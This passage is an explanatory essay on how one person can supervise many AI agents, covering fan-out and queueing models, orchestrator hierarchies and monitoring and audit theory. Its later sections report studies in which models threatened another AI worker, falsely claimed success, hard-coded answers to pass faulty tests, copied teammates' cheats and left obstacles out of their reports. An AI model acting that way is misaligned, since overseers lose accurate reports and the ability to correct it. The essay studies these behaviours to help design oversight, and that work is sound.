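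If the overseer needs another 10 minutes to review each result properly, each agent takes 15 minutes of attention and the fan-out drops to 30 ÷ 15 = 2. Two people with identical agents could therefore report running two and six, only because one checks more carefully than the other. The more harm an error would do, the more checking is worth doing, which reduces the number of agents one person can supervise.

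Agents that can work for longer on their own help less than one might expect. If 30 minutes of work takes 10 minutes to review, then 60 minutes of work will probably take 20. With 5 minutes for instructions, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 25 = 2.4. A four-hour run gives 240 ÷ 85, or about 2.8, and no run gets past 3, because every half-hour of work still brings 10 minutes of review. To supervise more agents than that, the overseer has to review faster or leave some of the work unread. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents produce 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those speeds, an overseer who read every line could not keep up with even one agent. (Agents also spend time searching files and running tests, so the real gap is smaller.)

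Olsen and Wood doubt the formula's assumption that interaction time stays the same however many machines there are. They divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots to decide which needs help, recalling that robot's situation, working out what to do, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command is a minor part. The time spent choosing and recalling should grow with the fleet. If every extra agent added half a minute to each interaction, the fan-out in the first example would fall from six to four, because a fifth agent would raise interaction time to 7 minutes, and 30 ÷ 7 is less than five.

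Overseers may also have other work to do. Gallup found that managers spend a median of 40% of their time on their own work, and that those who spend more tend to have smaller teams. An overseer who spent 40% of the day on other work would reduce a fan-out of six agents to 3.6.

Sometimes the work itself limits how many agents can help. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation. If there is only one target to reach, a second robot doesn't help. In Long and colleagues' example, Amelia has three agents for five jobs and considers adding a fourth to finish sooner. She keeps three because two of the jobs have to wait for others, so a fourth agent wouldn't reduce the number of rounds.

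### Why agents end up waiting

Fan-out is calculated from averages, as if each agent finished just as the overseer became free. In practice, three agents may finish together, as Kustra's sometimes did, and then none may finish for 15 minutes.

A simple queue shows what irregular timing does. Suppose that requests reach the overseer at random, that each takes 5 minutes on average but some take much longer, and that the overseer deals with them in order. If u is the share of the overseer's time that they take up, the average wait before the overseer gets to a request is

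5 minutes × u ÷ (1 − u).

The average wait is 5 minutes at 50% use, 20 at 80%, 45 at 90%, and 95 at 95%. It rises steeply because the overseer needs spare time to catch up after several requests arrive together. A 15-minute backlog takes half an hour to clear at 50% use, because new requests take up half of that time. At 90% use, it takes two and a half hours, and another backlog will probably form before it clears.

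This version exaggerates the problem for a fixed fleet, because a waiting agent doesn't send new requests. The following figures allow for that and assume that agents average 30 minutes of running time and 5 minutes of needed attention, with both times varying at random.

| Agents in the fleet | Overseer busy | Average wait for attention | Agents at work, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 1 minute | 1.7 |
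| 4 | 53% | 3 minutes | 3.2 |
| 7 | 81% | 8 minutes | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 17 minutes | 5.7 |
| 12 | 99% | 26 minutes | 5.9 |

With seven agents, fewer than five are working, instead of the expected six. Going from seven agents to ten adds less than one working agent, doubles the wait and leaves the overseer almost no time to think. When each agent needs 15 minutes of attention, as in the example with proper review, even agents in a fleet of three wait an average of 12 minutes.

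An idle agent costs little, but the overseer may have forgotten the details of its job by the time they return to it. An agent waiting for a yes or no may also be holding up everything that depends on its work. Answering short questions before starting a long review keeps those agents from waiting until the review is done.

The robotics paper *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, combined an experiment on teams of operators with a computer simulation. The simulation suggested that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity.

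### How well fan-out predicts the real number

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), 12 people directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots. In each eight-minute session, the robots had to carry objects out of a maze, and any robot still inside at the end was lost. For each pickup, the person had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying an object in a robot's video. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

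People collected more objects with six robots than with two or four, but adding two more didn't help. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with smaller teams. The best team size was between four and six. The time people spent on each interaction hardly changed with team size, contrary to what Olsen and Wood expected. The researchers estimated that people instead became worse at choosing which robot to help.

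Crandall and Cummings then compared these results with the predictions of four existing methods, none of which was consistently right. Olsen and Wood's method, and a version of Olsen and Goodrich's, gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams. People with only two robots had time to keep changing the robots' routes, which made the robots appear to need attention more often than they did. A formula that added waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low. A method that also accounted for the robots' performance usually gave low estimates too.

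More recent studies have found the opposite error. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fan-Out Revisited* that older models of neglect time, the period for which a robot operates without attention, confuse how long the robot can manage alone with how long the person thinks it can. In their revised model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the fan-out a person achieves falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. In their experiment, the revised model predicted fan-out better than the two most common older models, both of which overestimated it. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports three experiments that support the revision and calls the older predictions "overly optimistic".

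The 2007 results make it hard to say that the older formulas always overestimate how many machines one person can supervise. Still, the formulas are unreliable, and the recent tests suggest that an overseer should treat their answer as a ceiling. The revision also shows that an overseer can change the number by choosing how long to leave each agent alone. Suppose an agent can work alone for 30 minutes, but an overseer who trusts it too little spends 5 minutes on it every 10 minutes. That overseer can manage only two agents, not six. An overseer who trusts it too much and comes back after an hour will find that it stopped halfway through, so a fleet of six has only three at work on average. Both could do better by recording how long the agent lasts on different kinds of job. It is harder to tell when an agent has stopped doing useful work than when a simulated robot has, because a robot that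 hits a rock stands still, while an agent that has misunderstood the task keeps producing files.

Perkins also studied operators who command robots in groups. Grouping lets one person direct more robots, but the operator sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. Putting AI managers between the overseer and the agents probably involves the same trade-off.

### Tests with coding agents

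Long and colleagues provide some of the first figures for AI agents, drawn from two separate samples. The first was 14 developers they interviewed, all of whom regularly used agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the group ran between two and four. The most each developer had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who had assigned small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions.

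Most of the 14 developers had started running several agents at once to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for one. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. One, who ran five or six at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. Another had forgotten what they told the agent in the first window by the time they returned to it.

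The second sample was 16 developers who tested ParallelPilot, a tool that Long and colleagues built to reduce this effort. It warns the user when two jobs will change the same file, keeps a summary of each session, and shows a board where an agent's card blinks when the agent needs an answer. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small jobs on one project with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six jobs on a second project without it. The researchers varied the order and which project was paired with the tool. Nearly all the developers considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at running agents in parallel.

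With the tool, they completed 5.69 jobs on average instead of 4.19, and the number of jobs completed per minute rose by 63%. The largest number of agents they ran at once rose from 2.31 to 3.25 on average. Their ratings of how easily they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 out of seven. This suggests that part of the normal limit comes from poor tools rather than fixed limits on human attention. It also fits the queueing model, since agents spend less time idle when their requests are noticed promptly.

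The developers did not clearly feel more in control. Their ratings rose from 3.94 to 4.31 for control and from 3.94 to 4.13 for success in redirecting an agent. Neither increase was statistically significant, although a test with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. One developer preferred to work without the tool, partly for fear of giving up control, and admitted to "not thinking as hard" while using it.

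The 63% probably overstates what the tool would do for everyday work. The researchers left out reviewing and merging code to concentrate on coordination. In the earlier example, 10 minutes of review cut the fan-out from six to two, and a tool that shortens only the other 5 minutes can't raise it much. The jobs were also small, and 14 of the 16 developers finished all six with the tool, so the test provides little evidence of how they would cope with a larger fleet or a full day.

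The consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran a much larger survey, of 1,488 workers, on AI use in general. Reported productivity fell among those who used more than three AI tools. BCG calls the mental exhaustion that can come from overseeing too much AI "brain fry", and one of Long and colleagues' interviewees independently used almost the same words to describe running several sessions at once.

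The survey is better evidence that switching between systems is tiring than that people can supervise only three agents, or any other particular number. The workers judged their own productivity, and exhausted people may underestimate what they have done. The survey also counts tools rather than agents. One coding tool can run ten agents, while a worker with four tools might use a chatbot, a translator, a note-taker and an image generator without supervising any agents. People with many tools may also have more demanding or fragmented jobs, which could tire them whatever software they used.

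### A limit of about ten

The management scholar Thomas Davenport puts the limit at about ten agents per person. VirtusLab's *Span of control = how many agents you can effectively supervise* reports that the software engineer Addy Osmani runs five to ten in parallel but reaches his personal maximum at around five. In Rentier Digital's *Jack Dorsey Just Fired 4,000 Managers at Block*, the blogger claims to manage 150 agents, which process orders, update product listings and website content, and monitor systems.

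These numbers describe different amounts of supervision, so they conflict less than they appear to. If agents run for 30 minutes at a time, an overseer can spend three minutes on each run with ten agents, but only 12 seconds with 150. Even if every agent needed attention only once in an eight-hour day, an overseer with 150 could give each one about three minutes.

In three minutes, a supervisor may be able to look at test results and approve a small fix, but not read a substantial change. Twelve seconds is enough only if most runs need no human attention, which may be true of routine order processing when software reliably flags the exceptions. The blogger is then much like Woodward's factory supervisors, who could have 50 or more workers because the work was standardised and the workers did not depend on one another. The post is a weak source, and a claim to manage 150 agents doesn't show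 how well they do their work. But the research on spans doesn't rule out that number for this kind of job.

Davenport's figure of ten is therefore a reasonable rough ceiling for work the overseer can check in a few minutes, but much too high for work that needs careful reading. An overseer can find a better number by recording how long runs last and how much attention each one takes, including review, then calculating the fan-out from those times and supervising somewhat fewer agents than that.

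An overseer can also skip the formula and add agents one at a time until output stops rising, as Olsen and Wood describe for robots. They found this method slow because it takes many trials to tell a real difference from chance. The overseer should count only work that has passed a proper review, since the number of jobs marked as finished can keep rising after the overseer has begun to miss errors.

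## Supervising through AI managers and teams of agents

When a firm has more workers than one manager can supervise, it usually adds a layer of managers. An overseer can do the same by putting one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of others. The orchestrator divides the job, assigns the parts and collects the results. If each orchestrator can direct ten agents and the overseer can direct ten orchestrators, one person can be responsible for 100 agents doing the work.

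Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, doubts that even a group of people could keep track of more than about ten agents, and argues that the law should ban large swarms. One economic theory of hierarchy gives reasons for the same pessimism, while another explains why layers of management might work anyway.

### What gets lost between layers

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson tried to explain why firms don't grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out his argument at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. He started from experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass descriptions and arguments along a chain. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings,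 and some opinions were reversed, yet the people in the chain were often satisfied that they had left out only inessential details. In another chain, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and what began as an owl ended as recognisably a cat.

Williamson assumed that every handover loses the same share and that nobody recovers what is lost. If a is the share that survives one handover, an organisation with n levels keeps

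a^(n−1).

A chain that runs from an overseer through an orchestrator and a team leader to the agents that do the work has four levels and three handovers. If 90% of the overseer's intent survives each handover, the agents carry out about 73% of it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Giving each manager fewer subordinates doesn't necessarily help, because it requires more levels. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. Suppose that with ten subordinates, 85% of what is passed on survives each handover, so 72% remains after two handovers. With five subordinates there are three handovers, so closer supervision has to raise the share surviving each one to about 90% to match that.

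Williamson expected this loss even when subordinates want exactly what their superiors want, so his argument is relevant to AI agents whether or not they have goals of their own.

Part of the loss comes from retelling, and agents can avoid much of that. Software can give every agent at every level the overseer's original instructions, word for word. But the orchestrator still has to interpret them when it divides up the job, and its report to the overseer is still a retelling. The rest of the loss comes from limited capacity. A fully occupied executive can learn about new parts of the organisation only by learning less about the old ones. The same is true of an overseer who adds agents, however good the orchestrators are.

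The economists Marris and Mueller objected that effective monitoring could correct errors, so firms could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy can't be more faithful than the original. That holds when each person in a chain hears only from the one before. But a manager can also visit the factory floor, and an overseer can open the changed files. The 73% figure therefore best fits an overseer who relies entirely on what the orchestrator passes on.

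### Management by exception

The more hopeful theory is Luis Garicano's 2000 model, in which a hierarchy exists to make good use of knowledge. Workers learn to solve common problems and pass the rest up to managers, who specialise in rare, hard ones. Under this system of management by exception, an extra layer saves the time of the people who know most, because they never see the routine cases.

The number of subordinates a manager can have is then

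manager's time ÷ (questions per subordinate × time per question).

Suppose each worker meets 20 problems a day and solves 90% of them. The other two go to the manager, who spends 12 minutes on each. Each worker therefore takes 24 minutes of the manager's day, so a manager who works eight hours can supervise 20 workers. If the workers solve 95%, the manager can supervise 40. The formula is closely related to fan-out, since a worker who solves more problems alone runs for longer before needing attention.

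A second layer multiplies the saving. If agents meet 1,000 problems a day and solve 90%, 100 reach the orchestrators. If the orchestrators solve 90% of those, only ten reach the overseer. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of this literature, reports that early empirical work had confirmed many of the theory's main implications, though that work concerned human organisations.

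Williamson's theory predicts that when a person supervises agents through an orchestrator, results will drift from what the person wanted and the person's picture of the work will get worse with every layer. Garicano's theory predicts that the added layer will be worthwhile if most problems are routine and the hard ones are quick to explain. Both can be true of the same fleet, since questions may reach the person efficiently while the reports that come with them become less accurate.

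Management by exception relies on subordinates recognising which problems they can't solve, an important weakness when the subordinates are agents. Suppose that, of the 100 hard problems in the example, the agents recognise only 60 and give wrong answers to the other 40, which go up as finished work. The orchestrators solve 54 of the 60 and pass on six. The overseer gets six questions a day instead of ten, so the fleet appears to be doing better.

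The Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected suggest that agents more often ask too few questions than too many, so an overseer who gets few questions can't infer that the work is going well.

### Whether teams do better work

Layers and teams also use computing time, so they are worth having only if they improve the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. All had the same tools and prompts, and their computing budgets were matched.

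The results varied widely with the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time and a team with an orchestrator 63%. The work divides easily, because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. In a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, the single agent succeeded 57% of the time and the orchestrated team 28%. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team assigned separate agents to the recipe and the inventory, although the recipe could be found instantly with one lookup and every agent could already see the inventory. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was close to zero.

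Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. They tested models from 2025, and better models have since come out. If the threshold still holds, single agents now exceed it on many tasks where a team might once have helped.

In the paper, teams whose agents worked separately and never communicated "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These figures are estimates, based on records of the runs, of the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not counts of wrong answers. On four of the six sets of tasks combined, single agents failed 53% of the time and the separate agents 63%, about 1.2 times as often. An orchestrator may well catch mistakes, but these results don't show that it cuts the number of wrong answers by three-quarters.

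More recent experiments show larger gains on hard problems. Lattimer and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 23 of the hardest problems from a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a "phased organization" solved 78%. The researchers had noticed that a simple system sticks to one line of reasoning, so their phased system explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer. The phased system solved only about five more problems than the ordinary team, roughly 18 compared with 13.

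In a second set of tests, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, and which structure was better depended on the task. This fits the findings of Kim and colleagues, as does the gain in mathematics, where the success rate without a team was below 45%.

A team can also work without a manager. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system in which agents organise themselves by sharing their findings and progress. On a project based on pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, going from one agent to 1,024 raised the share of tests passed from 34% to 55%, an average gain of about two percentage points each time the number of agents doubled.

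These experiments measure how well agents perform but don't test whether a person can oversee them. A team that solves 78% of the problems may be harder to supervise than one that solves 35%, because the overseer has more to read to find out why it dropped a promising approach. This may not matter much where software can check the answer, but it matters more in open-ended work, where the overseer has to judge whether the team asked the right question.

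An orchestrator also has performance limits that resemble a human manager's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists clear accountability and easy debugging among the advantages of a central manager, since all the decisions are in one place. But if that manager gets confused, the whole system fails, and the manager's context window has to hold the state of the entire project. *Managing the Machine*, by Tambe, Gao and colleagues, quotes the documentation for LangGraph, a tool for building agent systems, which warns that more agents can overwhelm a single supervisor and recommends a hierarchy of specialised teams. So AI managers have a limited span of control too, and a fleet too large for one manager needs a hierarchy, which brings back the handovers that worried Williamson.

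Putting the most capable model at the top may help. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a project in which agents helped prove that the core of an operating system works correctly. For large changes, a very capable model ran the top-level agent, and cheaper models handled individual proofs. The cheaper models were adequate as long as they did not have to design the overall plan. This is roughly the arrangement recommended in Garicano's theory, although here the top model contributed most of its knowledge by planning in advance rather than by answering questions passed up to it. The strong model was also good at checking that the statements to be proved were meaningful. This part of such a project needs the most judgement, since a valid proof can still establish nothing of interest.

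### When a subordinate refuses

An orchestrator also has to deal with agents that don't do what it asks, and to tell the overseer what happened. Manager Coercion Bench, which Brazilek and colleagues published in July 2026, tests both. A model plays an employee of an analytics company who needs a small task done, such as tidying a data file, by another AI worker called Atlas. Nobody else can do it, and Atlas politely declines every time. The model can ask again, or report the task as complete or failed.

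Each time the model asks again, it rates the pressure it is applying from one (a plain request) to nine. The top two levels are threats to Atlas's standing or existence. The instructions don't call for any pressure. Six models each attempted ten office tasks three times in every version of the test.

The results differed by developer. In the basic version, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one of 60, and in the rest they at most described the task differently. Atlas ran on an Anthropic model, so the Claude models may have been lenient because they were dealing with a related model. Grok and Gemini were no gentler when Atlas was a copy of themselves, which makes that explanation seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out for Claude.

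Giving the models authority over Atlas made threats more common. In the basic version, the model was a coordinator with no power over Atlas. In versions without the visible pressure scale, the four models that made threats did so in 109 of 240 conversations as coordinators and in 166 of 240 as managers. An explicit instruction not to coerce Atlas ended the threats in every conversation. An overseer can easily add that instruction to an orchestrator's standing instructions.

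For the overseer, false reports are probably a bigger problem than threats. When the models had no way to report failure, Grok and Gemini each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations, although Atlas had done nothing. The other four models never falsely claimed success. When the models had the option to report failure, Grok made no false claims and Gemini made one. Even without that option, Gemini's false claims fell to five in 30 when the test left out a warning that it would lose the account if it failed.

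A report of failure is an exception in Garicano's sense, a problem passed up because nobody below can solve it. Management by exception assumes that such problems reach the person above, but in this test two models hid the problem when they had no approved way to report it. The same situation may arise by accident if an orchestrator must always return a finished result, perhaps because its output form has no field for failure.

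The researchers designed the scenario to provoke coercion, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. The models made threats but had no opportunity to carry them out. The reasoning of at least one model, DeepSeek, mentioned a possible test in ten of 30 conversations. The researchers have since added Fable 5, Opus 5, Sol and Terra to the benchmark's public leaderboard, and the original split should not be used to judge any developer's current models.

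### How cheating spreads through a team

In a team, agents also learn from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when some of that work is dishonest, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating, a form of metric gaming, meant tailoring the code to pass the faulty test anyway, for example by hard-coding the answer it expected.

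In the team versions, agents could open a record of code their teammates had submitted, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The following results all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, but from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
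| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The reviewer's result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on an AI manager to police a team. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed, yet it approved only one cheat in 172. Even so, a third of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat copied it. When an automatic test rejected the cheat instead of a reviewer, most agents copied it.

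Most experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, but some agents cheated without an example. In new teams with an empty record, 33% cheated in the first round, seemingly because they were told, in one sentence of the instructions, that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence. An overseer trying to be helpful could easily write something similar.

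Several other OpenAI models and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see one. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

### Whether people cheat for the same reasons

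Vaid compares these results with research on social norms. People tend to do what they see others in their group doing, and they break rules more often after seeing signs that others have broken one. On this account, the accepted cheat shows agents what the group tolerates. Much of that research concerns public behavior such as littering, so it is only indirect evidence about dishonesty at work, where employees may also worry about being caught, losing their jobs or letting colleagues down.

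The details of the experiments suggest that imitation among agents is partly a different process. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat showed an agent how to pass it, as well as setting a precedent. In one experiment, showing lone agents an unattributed working cheat raised cheating from four in 60 to 12 in 60, and telling them it was a teammate's accepted work made no further difference. A message from the cheater recommending the approach had no effect either. Agents were only somewhat less likely to copy a cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than as a teammate's (84 of 84).

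Approval also clearly matters, since reversing it reduced copying. But 68% of agents still cheated, even though the line announcing the reversal also said that the cheating teammate had been penalised. A manager who punishes one employee for fraud expects this to deter the others, partly because they fear the same treatment. These agents seem to have been deterred less than a manager would hope, as we would expect if deterrence depends on fear and copying depends mostly on having a solution that works.

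Cheating was also easier to stop than the 94% figure suggests. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had already seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the conversation, which Kustra did to repair confused agents, therefore seems to remove most of the bad example's effect too.

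In networks of 256 agents that each saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while those without one cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

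The last two rows of the table show that warnings worked well before anyone had ruled on the cheat, but poorly once the record showed it as accepted. Their effect also depended on where they appeared. A warning in the team's chat reduced cheating, while an honest agent's note in the record barely changed copying.

There are signs of the same process outside these experiments. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, cheating spread through a library where the agents shared accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour spreading through another swarm via a message board, but cautions that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. So some apparent contagion may be agents with similar inclinations finding the same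 place. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by randomizing what each agent sees, but they use a task that no honest agent could complete.

Someone who supervises through an orchestrator needs to manage the shared record as carefully as the agents. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which agents can't tailor their code to, and making sure warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested this yet.

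## What to monitor and how often to audit

Even if managers accept work only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid suggests, somebody has to decide what to test, and no one can check everything a fleet produces. In 1979 the management scholar Ouchi reduced the choice of what to check in human organisations to two questions: does the manager understand how the work produces its result, and can the manager measure the result?

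A manager who understands the process can use behaviour control, which means watching whether workers take the right steps. A manager who can measure the result can use output control, which means judging the result and leaving the steps to the workers. Ouchi gives examples where a manager can use both kinds of control, either one alone, or neither.

| | Result easy to measure | Result hard to measure |
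|---|---|---|
| Process well understood | Apollo moon programme: either kind of control | Tin-can plant: behaviour control |
| Process poorly understood | Fashion boutique: output control | Research laboratory: neither |

If every worker and machine in a tin-can plant follows the prescribed steps, the manager knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and leftover stock. The Apollo programme could have monitored either steps or results. Managers would normally choose the cheaper method, but a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of ground controllers watched every step. A research laboratory can use neither method, since the value of a discovery may not be clear for decades. It relies on hiring scientists whose long training has given them the right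 values, and on rituals such as seminars and publication that remind them what they are trying to achieve.

Ouchi's condition for behaviour control is that the manager understands the process, and software that logs an agent's every command doesn't supply that understanding. A record of 400 commands is of little use to an overseer who doesn't know what a good run would look like. Behaviour control suits a job like moving customer records by a fixed procedure. Output control suits making a slow program faster, because the overseer can time it. Deleting old data is more like the moon programme, because by the time the overseer can count the records, a mistake may be permanent. For open-ended research, an overseer can choose a good model and write standing instructions, but these are a weak substitute for a scientist's training.

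### Which signals are worth having

Most jobs fall somewhere between these cases and give the overseer several imperfect signals. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmstrom worked out which signals an employer should use when setting pay. The answer, which economists call the informativeness principle, is any signal that adds information about the worker's effort. If x is the output, y is another signal and a is effort, then y is worthless only when the probability of seeing x and y together has the form

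g(x, y) × h(x, a).

Effort then affects the odds only through output, so an employer who knows the output learns nothing more from y.

In the earlier mine example, a poor yield is twice as likely after slack work as after hard work. Suppose the owner can also measure how much lamp oil the miner burned, and that heavy use follows 90% of hard shifts and 30% of slack ones, whatever the yield. The probability of a poor yield with heavy oil use is then 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 after hard work and 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2 after slack work. The yield alone pointed to slacking, but the two signals together favour hard work by three to two. A flood report would also help, even though the miner doesn't cause floods, because flooding could also explain a poor yield.

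The principle matters for pay because workers dislike bonuses that depend on luck, and better signals reduce the role of luck. Agents don't need that protection, but an overseer can draw the same inference from the signals whoever did the work. In the basic theory, signals require no resources, but an overseer needs time to read them.

An agent's own report is the easiest signal to collect, but it is often weak. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

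A hypothetical example shows how little an overseer may learn from an agent's report of success. Suppose one job in ten hits an obstacle, and the agent reports plain success on all the other jobs and on 80% of the obstructed ones. Out of 100 jobs, 98 are reported as successes, and eight of those hide an obstacle. A report of success therefore lowers the chance of a hidden obstacle only from 10% to about 8%. Now suppose the overseer runs a test that every sound job passes but only one in ten obstructed jobs does. Among the jobs that pass, the chance of a hidden obstacle is about 1%. Once the overseer has seen the test result, the agent's summary of that result adds no information.

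### What a measure leaves out

It is risky to turn a useful signal into a target. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. (In 1989 a South Carolina teacher went further and gave pupils the answers.)

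In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, workers divide their attention among tasks, and the cost to them depends only on the total. A bonus for one task then draws attention from the others. The contract also has to account for risk. If the bonus rate is b, the random error in the measure has variance v, and r is the worker's dislike of risk, a bonus on a single task imposes a cost of

½ × r × b² × v.

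When a worker has only one task, the best bonus is smaller if the measure of performance is noisy. When the worker also has a second task that the employer can't measure, the best bonus for the first may be zero, even if the employer measures the first perfectly and the worker responds strongly to money.

For example, suppose a worker on a fixed wage spends four hours a day writing reports and four hours checking them. If the value of the day's work is the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of checking, it is 16. A bonus for each page then leads the worker to stay for nine hours, writing for eight and checking for one. The worker is trying harder, but the value of the day's work falls to eight.

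Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies besides a fixed wage. An employer can restrict the activities that compete for a worker's attention, or split the work between workers. If one worker gets the easily measured tasks and another gets the rest, a strong incentive in one job doesn't draw effort away from the other.

An agent earns no wage, so the theory applies only indirectly. But developers reward models for measured results during training, and overseers name measures in their prompts. The agent that closed support tickets before customers had confirmed a fix did roughly what the theory predicts, and pressure from a user to raise a score may make this behavior worse. The cause may be that an agent takes the shortest route to the measure in its instructions. Scarce attention is probably not the cause, since an agent can check its work without getting tired. Both remedies still make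 sense. An overseer can deny an agent permission to edit the tests, and can assign the security review of the code to a separate agent that has no score to raise.

### Audits as a threat

Checks on people do more than find bad work, because people change their behaviour when they expect a check. Someone who cares only about money will not cheat if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating.

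If padding an expense claim gains $100 and the penalty is $1,000, padding stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. Auditing one claim in five is enough if the auditors recognise more than half of the padded claims they open. The threat of a penalty requires little auditing because it also deters padding in the four claims that the auditors never open.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) tested the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. The typical grant was about $8,800, more than a village's normal annual budget. A village ordinarily had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, in randomly chosen subdistricts, officials learned before construction that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

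To measure theft independently, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. They also built four short roads of their own to learn how much material is lost when nobody steals any.

In villages with the ordinary audit risk, 27.7% of the spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages expecting an audit. Other ways of analysing the data gave reductions of between 4.8 and 9.1 percentage points, and Olken settles on about eight. The reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit, since it was about the same whether auditors visited during construction or only after the engineers had taken their measurements.

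Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain to be audited, because an audit doesn't guarantee that theft will be detected or punished. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of villages, but these were mostly missing receipts and skipped procedures, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were also rare. Olken estimates that only about 6% was missing where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure.

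As with the teachers, scrutiny also affected something nobody was checking, in this case who got jobs on the road. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on it in audited villages, which is a large effect given that about 30% of households overall had someone on the project. Officials may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do better work, but Olken finds some evidence that the hiring was a substitute for theft.

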